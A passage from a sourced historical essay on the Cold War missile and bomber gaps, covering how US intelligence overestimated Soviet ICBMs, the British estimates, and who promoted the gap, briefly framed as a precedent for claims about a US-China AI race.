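# The Cold War missile gap as a precedent for claims about an AI race

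## What the missile gap was

Between 1957 and 1961, many Americans believed that the Soviet Union had, or would soon have, more long-range nuclear missiles than the United States. This supposed lead was called the missile gap. In February 1960, the American intelligence agencies forecast that the Soviet Union would have 140 to 200 launchers ready to fire intercontinental ballistic missiles by mid-1961. It had 4, by the count American analysts later settled on, and the United States was ahead.

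The forecast comes from the National Intelligence Estimate *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*, which the agencies approved on 9 February 1960. The count of 4 comes from a history that two CIA analysts, Leonard Parkinson and Logan Potter, wrote in the early 1970s, reprinted in Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA volume on the episode. That count covers only launchers in the field. The Soviets could also have fired a few missiles from their test range at Tyuratam, in Kazakhstan, but the agencies counted those pads separately. Even with the test range included, the forecast was many times too high. The National Intelligence Estimate *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack* (1963) put the whole deployment of the first Soviet intercontinental missile at four launchers in one complex.

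### Missiles, launchers and bomber bases

An intercontinental ballistic missile, or ICBM, is a rocket that can carry a nuclear warhead from one continent to another in about half an hour. A bomber needed many hours, and fighters and anti-aircraft missiles had some chance of stopping it on the way. The CIA's *What was the Missile Gap?* notes that there was no defence against a ballistic missile once it was launched.

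Speed mattered because the United States relied for retaliation mainly on bombers that sat on open airfields, then called "soft" bases. The bombers belonged to Strategic Air Command (SAC), the part of the Air Force that ran its nuclear bombers and land-based missiles. Missiles arriving with little warning might destroy them before their crews could take off. Strategists call this a first strike, a surprise nuclear attack meant to destroy the other side's nuclear forces before it can use them. If a first strike could succeed, the threat of retaliation would deter war much less effectively. RAND, a research institute that worked largely for the Air Force, studied better warning and shelters for the aircraft on alert as remedies against missile attack.

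A first strike takes many missiles, because some fail and others miss. Allen Dulles, the Director of Central Intelligence, told senators in January 1960 that roughly a fifth of Soviet test missiles failed after launch. If one missile has an even chance of destroying a base, two have a 75 per cent chance and four about 94 per cent, so an attacker who wants near-certainty needs several missiles for each target. In the February 1960 National Intelligence Estimate, the agencies calculated that the Soviets would need 400 to 500 missiles on launchers in mid-1961 to be very confident of severely damaging SAC's air bases and the unprotected American missile sites. After 1961 they would need many more, because the United States planned to put many of its new missiles in "hardened" sites, built to survive anything but a close hit. If there was a period of danger, then, it was around 1961, and a crucial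 question for the agencies was whether Soviet leaders would rush to exploit it.

From late 1959 the agencies measured Soviet strength mainly in launchers, the pads or silos from which missiles are fired. A missile in a warehouse is no immediate threat. The August 1960 National Intelligence Estimate *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid–1965* explained that launchers are also a good measure of how much work a missile programme involves, because they require guidance stations, fuelling and testing equipment, storage and housing. For mid-1961 the February forecast had 175 to 270 missiles in the Soviet inventory and 140 to 200 on launchers, so a reader who mixes the two counts can produce a larger gap without any new information.

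A National Intelligence Estimate (NIE) is the agreed judgment of the American intelligence agencies on a question, with dissents in the footnotes. Howard Stoertz, a CIA officer, described the procedure in a 1968 talking paper included in the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970). A Board of National Estimates under the Director of Central Intelligence wrote the draft from contributions by all the agencies. Committees of technical specialists and outside advisers helped with the missile questions. The draft then went to the United States Intelligence Board for approval. The State Department, the Joint Staff and the intelligence chiefs of the armed services had seats on this board, and any member could dissent. In dissents on missiles, the Air Force often gave higher numbers and the Army lower ones. The estimate of August 1960 had thirty-six dissenting footnotes. The estimates were secret,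 so the public learned of the numbers through leaks, testimony and speeches.

### From Sputnik to September 1961

The alarm lasted about four years.

- On 26 August 1957 the Soviet news agency TASS announced the successful test of an ICBM.
- On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union used the same type of rocket to launch Sputnik, the first artificial satellite.
- On 7 November 1957 a group of outside advisers sent President Eisenhower the Security Resources Panel's *Deterrence & Survival in the Nuclear Age* (1957), better known as the Gaither Report. They feared that a surprise missile attack could cripple SAC as early as 1959 or 1960.
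- In December 1957 the intelligence agencies judged that the Soviets could have 500 operational ICBMs at some point between mid-1960 and mid-1961. Stoertz called this the greatest overestimate of the period.
- On 5 February 1959 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, announced that his country had organised the mass production of ICBMs.
- On 9 February 1960 the agencies approved the forecast of 140 to 200 launchers.
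- In April 1960 an interagency group that had gone through the Air Force's evidence reported that it could confirm only one operational site, the test range at Tyuratam. A member of the successor group, from the National Security Agency, told the story in *Reflections on the Soviet Strategic Missile Threat of 1960* (1981).
- On 1 August 1960 the agencies issued a new estimate and could not agree on a number. For mid-1961 the CIA expected about 150 launchers, the Army and Navy 50 and the Air Force 200.
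- In November 1960 John F. Kennedy, who had campaigned on the missile gap, won the presidency.
- By 8 May 1961 the agencies were re-examining their evidence and thought they might have to revise the figures, according to the *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), a memorandum for the CIA's head of analysis.
- On 21 September 1961, with photographs from the new Corona satellites and other fresh sources in hand, they cut their estimate of current Soviet strength to between 10 and 25 launchers.

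That last figure, from the National Intelligence Estimate *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), was still somewhat high. Even then, the Air Force dissented and estimated about 50.

### Three claims under one name

Bird and Bird define the "missile gap" as a growing perception that the Soviet Union was developing ICBMs earlier than the United States, in greater numbers and with far more capability. Politicians and journalists used the phrase loosely, for at least three different claims: that the Soviets already had more missiles, that they soon would, and that having more would let them attack the United States or blackmail it. Each claim needs its own evidence, because any of them could have been true without the next.

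The claim about the present had little support in the secret estimates. In February 1960 the agencies estimated that the Soviet Union had about ten operational ICBMs at the start of that year and would have 35 on launchers by the middle of it. They also thought Soviet leaders probably believed their forces could devastate American cities but could not prevent the nuclear devastation of the USSR in return. The alarm grew out of a real Soviet first, the ICBM test of August 1957, but the Soviets did not turn it into a lead in deployed weapons. The United States fielded its first ICBM unit in 1959, and Bird and Bird conclude that by 1961, and probably as early as 1959, the gap ran in America's favour. The Soviets did have many shorter-range missiles. In September 1961 the agencies counted about 250 to 300 launchers for missiles with ranges of 700 and 1,100 nautical miles. Most were within reach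 of NATO targets in Europe, but the missiles could not reach the contiguous United States.

The official estimates mainly supplied forecasts. The February 1960 figures rose from 140–200 Soviet launchers in mid-1961 to 350–450 in mid-1963, and nearly all the public argument was about projections like these. A gap also required a figure for American forces, and Stoertz pointed out in the CIA talking paper that American intelligence did not make that comparison. Critics and defenders of the Eisenhower administration made it, by setting the expected Soviet force beside the American force then on order. The gap they argued about was the difference between an American plan, which officials could look up, and a Soviet plan, which they had to infer. Discovering that the Soviets had hardly any missiles in 1960 could not settle the argument, because nobody's forecast depended on their having many yet.

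The word "would" was also ambiguous. In 1959 the Secretary of Defense, Neil McElroy, testified that the Soviets could have a three-to-one superiority in missiles in the near future. A year later his successor, Thomas Gates, told Congress that there was no missile gap, and explained that analysts were now estimating what the Soviets intended to build rather than what they could build. Several senators suspected a trick. Dulles told them repeatedly that the estimate had also changed because his analysts had better evidence about actual Soviet decisions. The distinction between intention and capability was sound in any case. What a country could build if it gave up other things is an upper limit, and treating that limit as a prediction will produce a gap against almost any capable rival.

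The agencies disagreed about whether more missiles would let the Soviets launch an attack or use blackmail. The majority thought in February 1960 that the Soviets would need 400 to 500 launchers to strike SAC's bases with confidence, and that even then they would be open to retaliation from bombers already in the air, some of the protected missile sites, and aircraft carriers and submarines at sea. The majority judged that Soviet planners would not call such a force "decisive military superiority", though it would have powerful psychological and political effects. Building it by 1961 would have taken a crash programme, and the agencies saw no sign of one. The head of Air Force intelligence disagreed, arguing in a footnote to the National Intelligence Estimate that the Soviets were seeking decisive superiority, to exploit politically or, if necessary, by launching the missiles. His estimate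 of 185 launchers for mid-1961 was within the majority's range, so for that date they disagreed less about the number than about what the Soviets wanted the missiles for and how well the missiles would work.

The majority's position was less reassuring six months later. In the August 1960 National Intelligence Estimate, the agencies wrote that a Soviet programme on the scale the CIA expected would be large enough to threaten SAC's bases at the beginning of 1961, and could severely damage most of them, with high assurance, late that year. The programme the Air Force expected could do so by about mid-1961, with some 200 launchers. That looks much lower than the earlier requirement of 400 to 500, partly because the new estimate covered "most" of the air bases, while the earlier calculation also included unprotected missile sites and required "very high" assurance. But the agencies also admitted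 that such calculations varied too much with their assumptions to be a reliable basis for estimating how many missiles the Soviets wanted. So the official documents did contain a version of the claim about attack, but a conditional one, in which the bases would be in danger for a while if the Soviets built this many missiles and the missiles were this accurate. Some Air Force generals dropped the conditions and said publicly that the Soviet Union could destroy America's retaliatory forces.

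The September 1961 estimate dropped the launcher count that the earlier conditional claim depended on. The agencies now judged that the Soviets had 10 to 25 launchers, which posed a grave threat to some American cities but only a limited one to American nuclear forces. They also judged that most of the Soviet ability to strike the United States lay in bombers and submarines.

A gap claim is a statement that a rival is ahead, will soon be ahead, or is close behind in a capability that matters for security. People now make such claims about American and Chinese artificial intelligence. One is that China will win an AI race if America slows down, an argument that Alvin Wang Graylin describes and rejects in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*. Another, in the Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, is that the American lead in the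 best models has shrunk from an estimated 12 to 14 months to two or three. These claims are compared to the missile gap because they also bear on costly decisions about how fast to build. *Fear of China’s AI Is the New Missile Gap* (Vagle, 2026) makes the comparison explicitly.

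## How thin evidence became large missile estimates

American intelligence agencies overestimated Soviet bombers a few years before they overestimated Soviet missiles, and they used much the same method both times. They worked out how many weapons Soviet factories could produce, decided how many Soviet leaders must want, and became more confident when the two numbers agreed.

### The bomber gap

In the mid-1950s the agencies expected the Soviet Union to build hundreds of bombers that could reach the United States. The supposed Soviet lead became known as the bomber gap. The journalist Fred Kaplan reconstructed the episode, mostly from interviews, in a chapter of *The Wizards of Armageddon* (1983) that Bird and Bird reprint. In April 1954, at a rehearsal for the May Day air show in Moscow, American air attachés saw at least 12, perhaps 20, of the jet bombers that the Americans called Bisons.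 They counted 28 at another display on 13 July 1955. Air Force Intelligence assumed that the Soviets had built about twice as many as they flew.

To predict future production, the analysts turned to the factory. The Soviets made all their Bisons at one plant, at Fili in Moscow. Americans could not go in, but they could watch the finished aircraft take off. The Air Force estimated the plant's output in steps:

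- Analysts calculated the floor space from captured German aerial photographs of the Second World War, and added any extensions that the attachés had seen since.
- They worked out the most efficient use of that space and assumed that the plant ran two shifts.
- They applied a learning curve, a rule that American aircraft companies used to predict how production speeds up as workers gain experience. If each doubling of total output saves 20 per cent of the labour per aircraft, for example, the hundredth aircraft takes less than a quarter of the labour of the first.
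- They assumed that the Soviets would open a second plant once Fili had reached its best rate.

The 1956 National Intelligence Estimate predicted that the Soviets could have 500 intercontinental bombers within four or five years. American studies of targets had concluded that the Soviets would need about that many to destroy everything analysts thought they wanted to destroy. At one point the Air Force expected 600 to 800 Bison bombers.

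The agreement between the two figures of 500 was weaker evidence than it seemed. Nobody had observed the second shift or the second plant, and in Kaplan's account the analysts accepted whatever fitted their view of Soviet aims and discounted the rest. If analysts choose assumptions about a factory because those assumptions produce the expected number of bombers, the result is not evidence that the expectation was right.

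The challenge came from Edward Proctor, who ran the part of the CIA that studied the Soviet economy. The CIA had no mandate for military analysis at the time, but Proctor's staff calculated Soviet military spending, which gave them access to the bomber data. They knew how to read the factory markings on Soviet goods, and they treated the Bison's tail number as another serial number. In the attachés' photographs, the numbers ended in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 or 30 to 34, but never in 15 to 19 or 25 to 29.

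The Air Force's calculations worked only if the Fili plant produced Bisons in batches of ten. The tail numbers suggested batches of five, as did markings that gave the date of manufacture. About as much time had passed between aircraft 22 and 24 as between 24 and 31, so the plant would hardly have had time to build aircraft 25 to 30.

The finding that the plant built bombers in batches of five halved the estimate and undermined the assumptions around it. A plant of that size with such small batches was probably not working two full shifts, and the Soviets had little reason to build another. They also did not seem to be in a hurry to acquire 500 bombers.

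The Air Force replied that the sample was too small, and that missing tail numbers did not outweigh the factory floor space, the air show and the prevailing view of Soviet intentions. The air show was hard to explain. The Soviets may have flown every Bison they had. Some analysts later wondered whether the same aircraft had flown past twice, but nobody confirmed it.

Sputnik ended the dispute in October 1957, before either side had won. The agencies dropped the large bomber projections. According to Kaplan, they could do so and still believe that the Soviets wanted a large force to attack the United States, because they now thought the Soviets had decided to make it a missile force.

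### Where the figure of 500 came from

Kaplan goes further and says that Air Force Intelligence replaced the word "bombers" with "ICBMs" and kept the number 500. Testing this claim requires distinguishing between several estimates that all give a figure of 500 missiles but for different dates.

The earliest estimate is the National Intelligence Estimate of 12 November 1957, which Kaplan cites from a 1963 memorandum. It projected that the Soviets would have 500 operational ICBMs at the end of 1962, or at the end of 1961 with a crash programme. Four weeks later, the agencies gave a more pessimistic forecast in the CIA's *The Soviet ICBM Program* (1957). They expected the Soviets to have up to ten prototype missiles ready between mid-1958 and mid-1959, 100 missiles about a year after that, and 500 two or at most three years after the first ten. That meant the Soviets would reach 500 between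 mid-1960 and mid-1962.

Stoertz's talking paper for the CIA gave the December projection as mid-1960 to mid-1961. Adding two years to each end of the range for the first missiles, and leaving out the three-year case, gives the same dates. The November dates were probably later because the agencies had not yet brought forward the start of the programme. The CIA's briefing note of 11 December, *Soviet ICBM and Other Ballistic Missiles* (1957), records that the agencies had just moved their estimate for the first operational missiles from 1960–1961 to between mid-1958 and mid-1959.

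In August 1958 the agencies pushed their dates back slightly. *Soviet Capabilities in Guided Missiles and Space Vehicles*, an estimate since published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, projected that the Soviet Union would have its first ten missiles in 1959 and 500 in 1961, or 1962 at the latest. The agencies had now changed the dates twice in nine months but kept the figure of 500.

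In December 1957 the agencies wrote that they had "arbitrarily defined" a substantial capability as 500 missiles with trained units at completed sites. In August 1958 they explained in a footnote that they had chosen 100 and 500 arbitrarily, to give some measure of Soviet capacity, and that the figures were not an estimate of what the Soviets required or would stockpile. The agencies were estimating how soon the Soviets could have 500 missiles if they tried, which is a weaker claim than the one Kaplan attributes to them.

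However, the figure of 500, though arbitrary, matched the number of bombers that the agencies had been predicting a year earlier. Stoertz also listed the Soviet cutback in bombers, "presumably in favor of missiles", among the influences on the estimators. This is good support for Kaplan's wider point that belief in a large Soviet attack force persisted after the bombers failed to appear. His narrower claim that the Air Force simply carried the number over from bombers to missiles is plausible, but neither the 1957 nor the 1958 conclusions explain why the agencies picked 500.

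Officials could easily read this yardstick as a forecast. The agencies also wrote in December 1957 that the Soviet Union would seek a "substantial" ICBM capability as rapidly as possible. They had defined "substantial" as 500 missiles, so an official who read both sentences could reasonably conclude that the Soviets would build 500 by about 1961.

Repeating the number each year added no evidence for it. The agencies had recognised this danger in March 1957, when they reviewed their 1954 missile estimate in the *Validity Study of NIE 11-6-54*. The study described firm evidence as "still extremely meager" outside a few cases, and warned that an estimate's agreement with its predecessor did not show that the predecessor was valid.

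### The forecasts of 1960

From late 1959 the agencies tried to estimate what the Soviets would actually deploy. U-2 spy planes, which had been flying over the Soviet Union since 1956, had given them better photographs. Kaplan writes that the Air Force used these to apply the old method to missile factories, starting from floor space, assuming efficient use and a learning curve, and then adding more plants. Parkinson and Potter, the CIA historians in Bird and Bird, report that the low end of the February 1960 forecast was based on the output of one plant and the high end on that of two.

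The estimates also still relied on an assumed Soviet aim. In the foreword to the February 1960 National Intelligence Estimate, the CIA and the other agencies called their judgment of Soviet force goals the critical feature of the document, and said they had based it partly on calculations of how many missiles the Soviets would require for various purposes. Those calculations depended heavily on how accurate the Soviets expected their missile to become and what they expected the Americans to build. In a companion estimate of November 1959, the agencies acknowledged a "paucity of positive intelligence" and said they had therefore given considerable weight to Soviet requirements, Soviet abilities in related fields and American experience with missiles.

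The table compares the February 1960 forecasts with the number of launchers the Soviets actually had. The actual figures come from later analysis, as given by Parkinson and Potter.

| Date | Agencies' forecast | Air Force forecast | Actual launchers | Agencies' forecast divided by actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 35 | 35 | 4 | 9 |
| Mid-1961 | 140–200 | 185 | 4 | 35–50 |
| Mid-1962 | 250–350 | 385 | 38 | 7–9 |
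| Mid-1963 | 350–450 | 640 | 91 | 4–5 |

The forecast for mid-1961 was 35 to 50 times too high, and the one for mid-1963 was about four to five times too high. The ratio fell because the Soviets began to deploy newer missiles, which raised the true number. But the error in launchers grew, from between 136 and 196 in mid-1961 to between 259 and 359 in mid-1963. The 1961 ratio was so high largely because the Soviets had only four launchers. If they had built eight more, the forecast would have been 12 to 17 times too high, but the mistake would have mattered just as much to anyone planning American forces.

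The Air Force used the same evidence to estimate 640 Soviet launchers for mid-1963 and 880 for mid-1964. Its intelligence chief believed the Soviets had a better missile and sought decisive superiority. Most of the difference between the estimates for the later years therefore came from opinions about Soviet aims, which photographs of factories could not settle.

Six months later the agencies could not agree even on a range. In the August 1960 estimate they set out three possible Soviet programmes:

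- Programme A would give the Soviets 400 ICBMs by mid-1963. Dulles thought this the nearest to the truth.
- Programme B would give them 700. The Air Force chose this one, and wanted the same rate of growth continued through 1965.
- Programme C would give them 200. The Army and Navy chose it.

The State Department, the Joint Staff and an office under the Secretary of Defense expected a programme between A and B. The Soviets had 91 launchers in mid-1963. The figure for programme C was about twice that number, the figure for A more than four times and the figure for B almost eight times.

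The Army and Navy had changed their estimate most. In February they had expected about 140 launchers in mid-1961, and by August they expected 50. (Kaplan dates the figure of 50 to February, but the February estimate itself has 140.) Kaplan writes that few people in the CIA or the Air Force took such low numbers seriously. They suspected the two services of wanting to deny the Air Force a share of the budget, and naval intelligence had a poor record, as its head had refused for years to believe that the Soviets had exploded an atomic bomb. These were reasons to distrust the two services but not evidence of Soviet launchers, and the Army and Navy estimate turned out to be the closest.

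### Good evidence on tests, poor evidence on deployment

On 14 February 1961, Sherman Kent, who chaired the Board of National Estimates, dictated an unusually frank note on the state of the evidence to prepare the Director of Central Intelligence for briefings in Congress. The note remained an unpublished draft until Stoertz found it and attached it to his 1968 review for the CIA.

Kent divided the evidence into two parts and thought the part on development and testing was reasonably strong. The agencies monitored the test flights and had photographed the test range, and he was confident they had detected virtually all the successful launches. From this they could work out the missile's range, general shape, propulsion and guidance with reasonable confidence, and its accuracy, reliability and warhead within tolerable margins of error. American scientists and engineers had checked the results.

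The evidence on production and deployment, however, was "fragmentary and equivocal". Kent wrote that the agencies would have preferred to give no numbers, but gave them because the ICBM was the one threat to which the United States had no answer. Stoertz added that American defence planners had pressed for figures. Both men described a demand for numbers that existed whether or not anyone could produce good ones.

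The technical knowledge, which also contained errors, came largely from radar and from telemetry, the radio signals a missile sends about its own flight. In August 1958 the agencies thought the missile probably carried 2,000 pounds and possibly 5,000. By 1960 they put its warhead at 6,000 pounds, which was right. A panel of missile experts that advised Dulles correctly estimated the missile's weight at about 500,000 pounds, but it put the thrust at 750,000 pounds when the true figure was a million. Analysts could reduce such errors because each new test flight gave them data to check their figures against. They had no comparable flow of evidence about launchers in the field.

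The analysts therefore had to infer deployment from testing. The 1960 edition of the Office of the Historian's *Soviet Capabilities in Guided Missiles and Space Vehicles* reports that an exhaustive re-examination had established no production rate and had positively identified no operational unit and no launch site besides the test range. The agencies still believed that the Soviets were producing the missile in series. They found Khrushchev's claim of mass production credible because almost three years had passed since the first test, most of the recent tests had succeeded and the Soviets were testing more often.

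It was a reasonable inference, and Parkinson and Potter call the continued testing the strongest evidence the agencies had. But testing shows only that a country can make a weapon work. The Soviet leaders had decided to deploy just a small force of their first missile, the SS-6, and press on with better designs. Stoertz records that American intelligence later dated this decision to some time in 1958. The SS-6 was huge, needed a great deal of support equipment and used supercooled fuel that could not stay in the missile for long. It was also the main rocket of the Soviet space programme, so the Soviets had a good reason to keep perfecting it even if they never meant to deploy it widely.

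### What the search failed to find

Some of the evidence suggested a small programme well before 1961. By August 1958 the Soviets had test-fired only six ICBMs, and Kaplan reports that the CIA's scientists had noticed a long pause in testing. Convair, which built the American Atlas missile, had found that a missile needed at least twenty tests before it was reliable enough to deploy. But the estimators did not know how long to wait for more tests before concluding that the Soviets had slowed down.

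In August 1959 Dulles put the question to his expert panel, headed by Laurence Hyland of Hughes Aircraft, with members from the missile industry and the armed services. In November 1958 the panel had counted ten tests and expected 20 to 30 more by the following July. The Soviets carried out only 15 more, for a total of 25 rather than the predicted 30 to 40. (The 1960 edition also has a count of 25, but it covers generally successful firings to 3,500 nautical miles or more, at a later date.) The panel concluded that the Soviet programme was "deliberate", and the agencies dropped their earlier view that it was a crash effort.

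The panel's forecast changed less than its description of the programme. It thought the Soviets could deploy only ten ICBMs in the short term but might have as many as 400 to 500 operational by late 1962. The panel had again kept the earlier figure of 500, this time as an upper limit, and had responded to the missing tests only by moving the date back. It also guessed that the first missiles would go to Polyarnyy Ural in northern Russia, where construction resembled that at the test range. The Soviets abandoned the work there in the same year.

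The search for launch sites also found little. The working group that reported in April 1960 had reviewed about 95 suspected locations. Apart from the test range, it rated none as confirmed or "probable", four as "possible", twelve as undetermined and the rest as doubtful or negative. One of the four possible sites was Plesetsk, where the Soviets were building SS-6 launchers, so the group had been right not to rule out a site just because it couldn't confirm it.

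The more launch sites the Soviets had, the more likely the U-2 flights were to find one. Suppose, for illustration, that the flights had covered a tenth of the places where the Soviets might put a site. They would have had a 90 per cent chance of missing a single site, but only about a 12 per cent chance of missing all of twenty sites scattered independently. The real chances were much harder to calculate, because the Soviets could have kept their sites away from the flight paths and the U-2 cameras had not yet reached Plesetsk. Still, finding nothing was some evidence against a large deployment, even if it was hardly any evidence against a small one.

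The best evidence of this kind could be gathered without finding a launcher. Proctor and his colleague Roland Inlow, who headed the CIA's missile branch, asked American contractors what it took to deploy missiles and used the answers to estimate what a Soviet programme of 500 missiles would need. Inlow concluded that it would take hundreds of thousands of construction workers, perhaps 500,000, and numerous factories. An effort on that scale should have left traces in many places, and the analysts could see none. The comparison assumed that the Soviets would build roughly as the Americans did. Nobody could be sure of that, but Soviet methods would have had to be very different for such a large programme to leave no visible traces.

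The Air Force argued that American intelligence was missing the evidence, since large parts of the Soviet Union remained unphotographed. That reasonably explained why nobody had seen the launchers, but Parkinson and Potter argue that it could not explain the missing support effort. In February 1960 Inlow told Dulles that the CIA's intelligence directorate had the equivalent of only 10 to 12 full-time analysts working on ICBM deployment, but that doubling or tripling that number would probably make little difference in the next year or two.

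According to Stoertz's summary, the estimators decided that an absence of firm evidence of deployment "could not be interpreted to mean absence of deployment", and they planned to adjust their figures gradually. That inference was sound for a handful of launchers, but the estimators applied it to a forecast of hundreds, where the missing evidence should have counted for much more. Adjusting gradually also meant starting from the old number, which the agencies had picked arbitrarily.

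### The British estimates

British intelligence used much the same raw intelligence as the Americans but was less alarmed about Soviet ICBMs. *Living in the shadow* (O'Daly, 2016), a doctoral thesis based on declassified British papers, follows the estimates of the Joint Intelligence Committee, which produced the British government's agreed assessments. The British had access to intelligence from the American radars in Turkey and the Aleutian Islands that tracked Soviet missile tests, and their own signals agency intercepted telemetry. They had not inflated their estimates of the Soviet bomber fleet either.

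The main difference was that British analysts generally expected a longer interval between testing a missile and deploying it, so a successful test in 1959 did not imply a large force in 1960. They also had intelligence, from a source that O'Daly could not identify, that the Soviets were slowing the ICBM programme to give priority to space vehicles. The Americans had put the same possibility to the Hyland panel, which still expected the Soviets to deploy the SS-6. In April 1960 the British thought that Soviet ICBMs might become operational in 1961 or 1962, and they had no evidence of series production.

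The British estimates were more accurate than the American ones, but they were still wrong. The Soviets had four launchers in the field by mid-1960, so the British date was somewhat late. In May 1959 the Joint Intelligence Committee had also said that the Soviets might have "hundreds" of ICBMs by 1962, which overlaps with the American forecast of 250 to 350 and is far above the actual 38. Assuming a longer interval kept the British from expecting a large force in 1960 or 1961, but it was no guide to how many missiles the Soviets wanted.

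O'Daly thinks British estimates were also freer from the interests of the armed services and industry. The Royal Air Force did have an interest but, unlike the US Air Force, it stood to gain from low estimates of Soviet missiles. In a 1960 review of British intelligence, Field Marshal Gerald Templer doubted that any air force could judge rockets dispassionately, since they threatened its reason for existing. O'Daly takes him to mean that the Royal Air Force might underestimate Soviet missiles in order to keep its bombers. The Air Ministry rejected this and said the committee system would expose any bias. If Templer was right, some of the British accuracy may have been luck, because the Soviet Union was in fact building very few ICBMs.

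The British did much worse with the shorter-range missiles that could reach Britain. The evidence of deployment was thin, the missiles could move by rail, and the committee used the kind of reasoning that had misled the Americans about ICBMs. In early 1958 it judged that Soviet industry could make as many missiles as the Soviets might need, though it had no evidence of production rates, locations or units. In 1959, after sightings of special wagons and liquid-oxygen transport in East Germany, it calculated that there was enough oxygen there to operate 100 missiles with a range of about 650 nautical miles. It thought the Soviets might have 700 to 800 missiles of this type altogether. A few months later the Americans estimated that the Soviets would have a total of 250 missiles in the 700-mile class in mid-1960.

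These estimates contributed to Britain's decision in 1960 to cancel Blue Streak, a ballistic missile it was developing. The government had planned to keep the missile in underground silos in southern England, and cancelled it partly because it feared that Soviet missiles could destroy it before launch. O'Daly found that ministers had relied on intelligence that later proved inaccurate.

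## Who promoted the gap and what they stood to gain

The American estimates of Soviet missiles were secret, but figures from them reached newspaper columns, Senate hearings and a presidential campaign. The people who spread these figures had usually seen only part of the intelligence. Many stood to gain money, office or influence if others believed them. Having something to gain does not make a person's claim false, but it is a reason to ask what the person knew and whether people with nothing to gain agreed.

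### The armed services and the CIA

The Air Force had the most to gain from a large Soviet missile force. Kaplan explains, in the chapter that Bird and Bird reprint, that each Soviet missile strengthened the case for a bigger SAC. It was one more target for American weapons, and it might destroy some of those weapons on the ground, so SAC would need extra ones to make up the losses.

SAC's intelligence officers went further than Air Force Intelligence. Around the late 1950s, Generals James Walsh and George Keegan gave briefings with photographs that supposedly proved the Soviets were hiding ICBMs in barn silos, medieval monasteries and isolated buildings. At the JFK Library's public discussion *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*, Kaplan said of such pictures that a missile in a tower is useless without command and supply facilities around it, and there were none.

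The Air Force responded selectively to warnings that its bombers were vulnerable. It agreed to spread the bombers over more bases and to keep some in the air, which justified buying more aircraft and wore out the old ones sooner. It refused to put them in underground shelters. Officers said shelters might cost $10 billion or more and might not protect the aircraft from radiation. Kaplan thinks the Air Force refused because shelters would have weakened the case for the other two measures, but the officers' objections could have been sincere.

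The Army and Navy stood to gain from low estimates, as their rivals suspected, but the Navy could also have gained from high ones. It was about to deploy Polaris, a missile carried on submarines that a first strike could hardly reach, and a serious threat to SAC's bases would have been a good argument for buying more of those submarines.

Budget interests predict the order of the estimates, with the CIA, which had no missiles to buy, between the Air Force and the other two services. But they explain much less about the size of the error. Stoertz, the CIA officer, recalled in a 1986 interview for WGBH's television series *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age* that the agencies had broadly agreed in 1957 and 1958. At that time the Army and Navy accepted a figure of 500 missiles, which did not help their budgets. The services later diverged, and their forecasts for mid-1961 were 45 launchers apart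 in February 1960 and 150 apart in August, although their budget interests were presumably the same in both months. The State Department had no missile budget either, and in August it expected more Soviet missiles than the CIA did.

Stoertz thought the services had split over how to read the lack of evidence. The Air Force took the pauses in Soviet testing to mean the Soviets were getting ready to deploy. The Army and Navy concluded that if nobody could find clear signs of deployment, there probably was none. Stoertz knew some of the officers and believed most were sincere. He said a SAC officer had a professional conviction that any big country would sensibly want a large intercontinental force. He also thought the Air Force had held on to its original estimate too long.

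John McCone, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission at the time and later ran the CIA, said in WGBH's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with John McCone, 1986* (1986) that the Pentagon had used the faulty estimate for political purposes.

The CIA had an interest too. The historian John Prados said at the JFK Library that the agency was trying to establish itself in military analysis, which the armed services regarded as their own territory, and Kaplan agreed. That ambition gave the CIA a reason to challenge the Air Force, but no obvious reason to prefer any particular estimate of Soviet missiles.

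### The Gaither report and RAND

Eisenhower originally asked the panel that wrote the Gaither Report only to evaluate shelters that would protect civilians from blast and fallout. Robert Sprague, the panel's co-director, explained in WGBH's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Robert Sprague, 1986* (1986) that the inquiry turned to SAC's bases because of R-290, a study RAND had finished by the time H. Rowan Gaither agreed to lead the panel in mid-May 1957. The study, directed by RAND strategist Albert Wohlstetter, concluded that SAC was highly vulnerable to a surprise attack.

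Eisenhower kept the panel's report secret and largely set its advice aside, but someone leaked its conclusions to the press. The panel had warned mainly about the future. According to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume III*, the report's main point was that the American position relative to the Soviet Union would be strongest during the next two or three years. Newspaper readers could easily mistake such a warning for a claim that the country was already behind, especially a few weeks after Sputnik.

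Sprague argued to Eisenhower in a private meeting that SAC needed a greater ability to retaliate. He and his colleagues had less obvious interests than the Air Force, but they had no independent information about Soviet missiles. Kaplan writes that they had no way of knowing how little evidence supported the estimates.

After 1958 the CIA stopped sending its estimates to contractors, including RAND. RAND's analysts then got their figures from the Air Force Chief of Staff, and few of them realised that these were higher than the other agencies' figures. They knew that estimates could be wrong, so they checked whether their conclusions would hold if the Soviets attacked with 150 or 250 missiles instead of 500. Even the lowest of these numbers was far too high. The Army and Navy would soon forecast 50 launchers, and the Soviets had only four in 1961.

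Wohlstetter brought the argument to a wider audience in "The Delicate Balance of Terror", published in *Foreign Affairs* in January 1959. He wrote that deterrence depended on what the United States would have left after a Soviet attack, not on how the two sides' missiles compared. That was a better argument than counting missiles, and it would have applied even if the two countries had equal numbers. But the danger was urgent only if the Soviets would soon have enough missiles to destroy SAC's bases, and Wohlstetter relied on the same estimates as everyone else for that. Kaplan says the article caused a sensation among defence experts and made the fear of a missile gap intellectually respectable.

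### The Lanphier affair

By the summer of 1958 a rumour was going around the Air Force that the Soviets were testing many more ICBMs than the CIA reported, and that somebody was keeping the evidence from Allen Dulles. Thomas Lanphier passed the rumour to Senator Stuart Symington, a Democrat from Missouri.

Symington and Lanphier both had reasons to want the missile gap to be real. Symington had been Secretary of the Air Force under President Truman, was a sharp critic of Eisenhower's defence policy and hoped to run for president in 1960. Lanphier was a war hero, famous for helping to shoot down the aircraft carrying the Japanese admiral Isoroku Yamamoto. He had been Symington's assistant at the Air Force and later president of the Air Force Association. In 1958 he was assistant to the president of Convair, the maker of the Atlas ICBM, which could expect larger orders if the Soviet programme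 was large.

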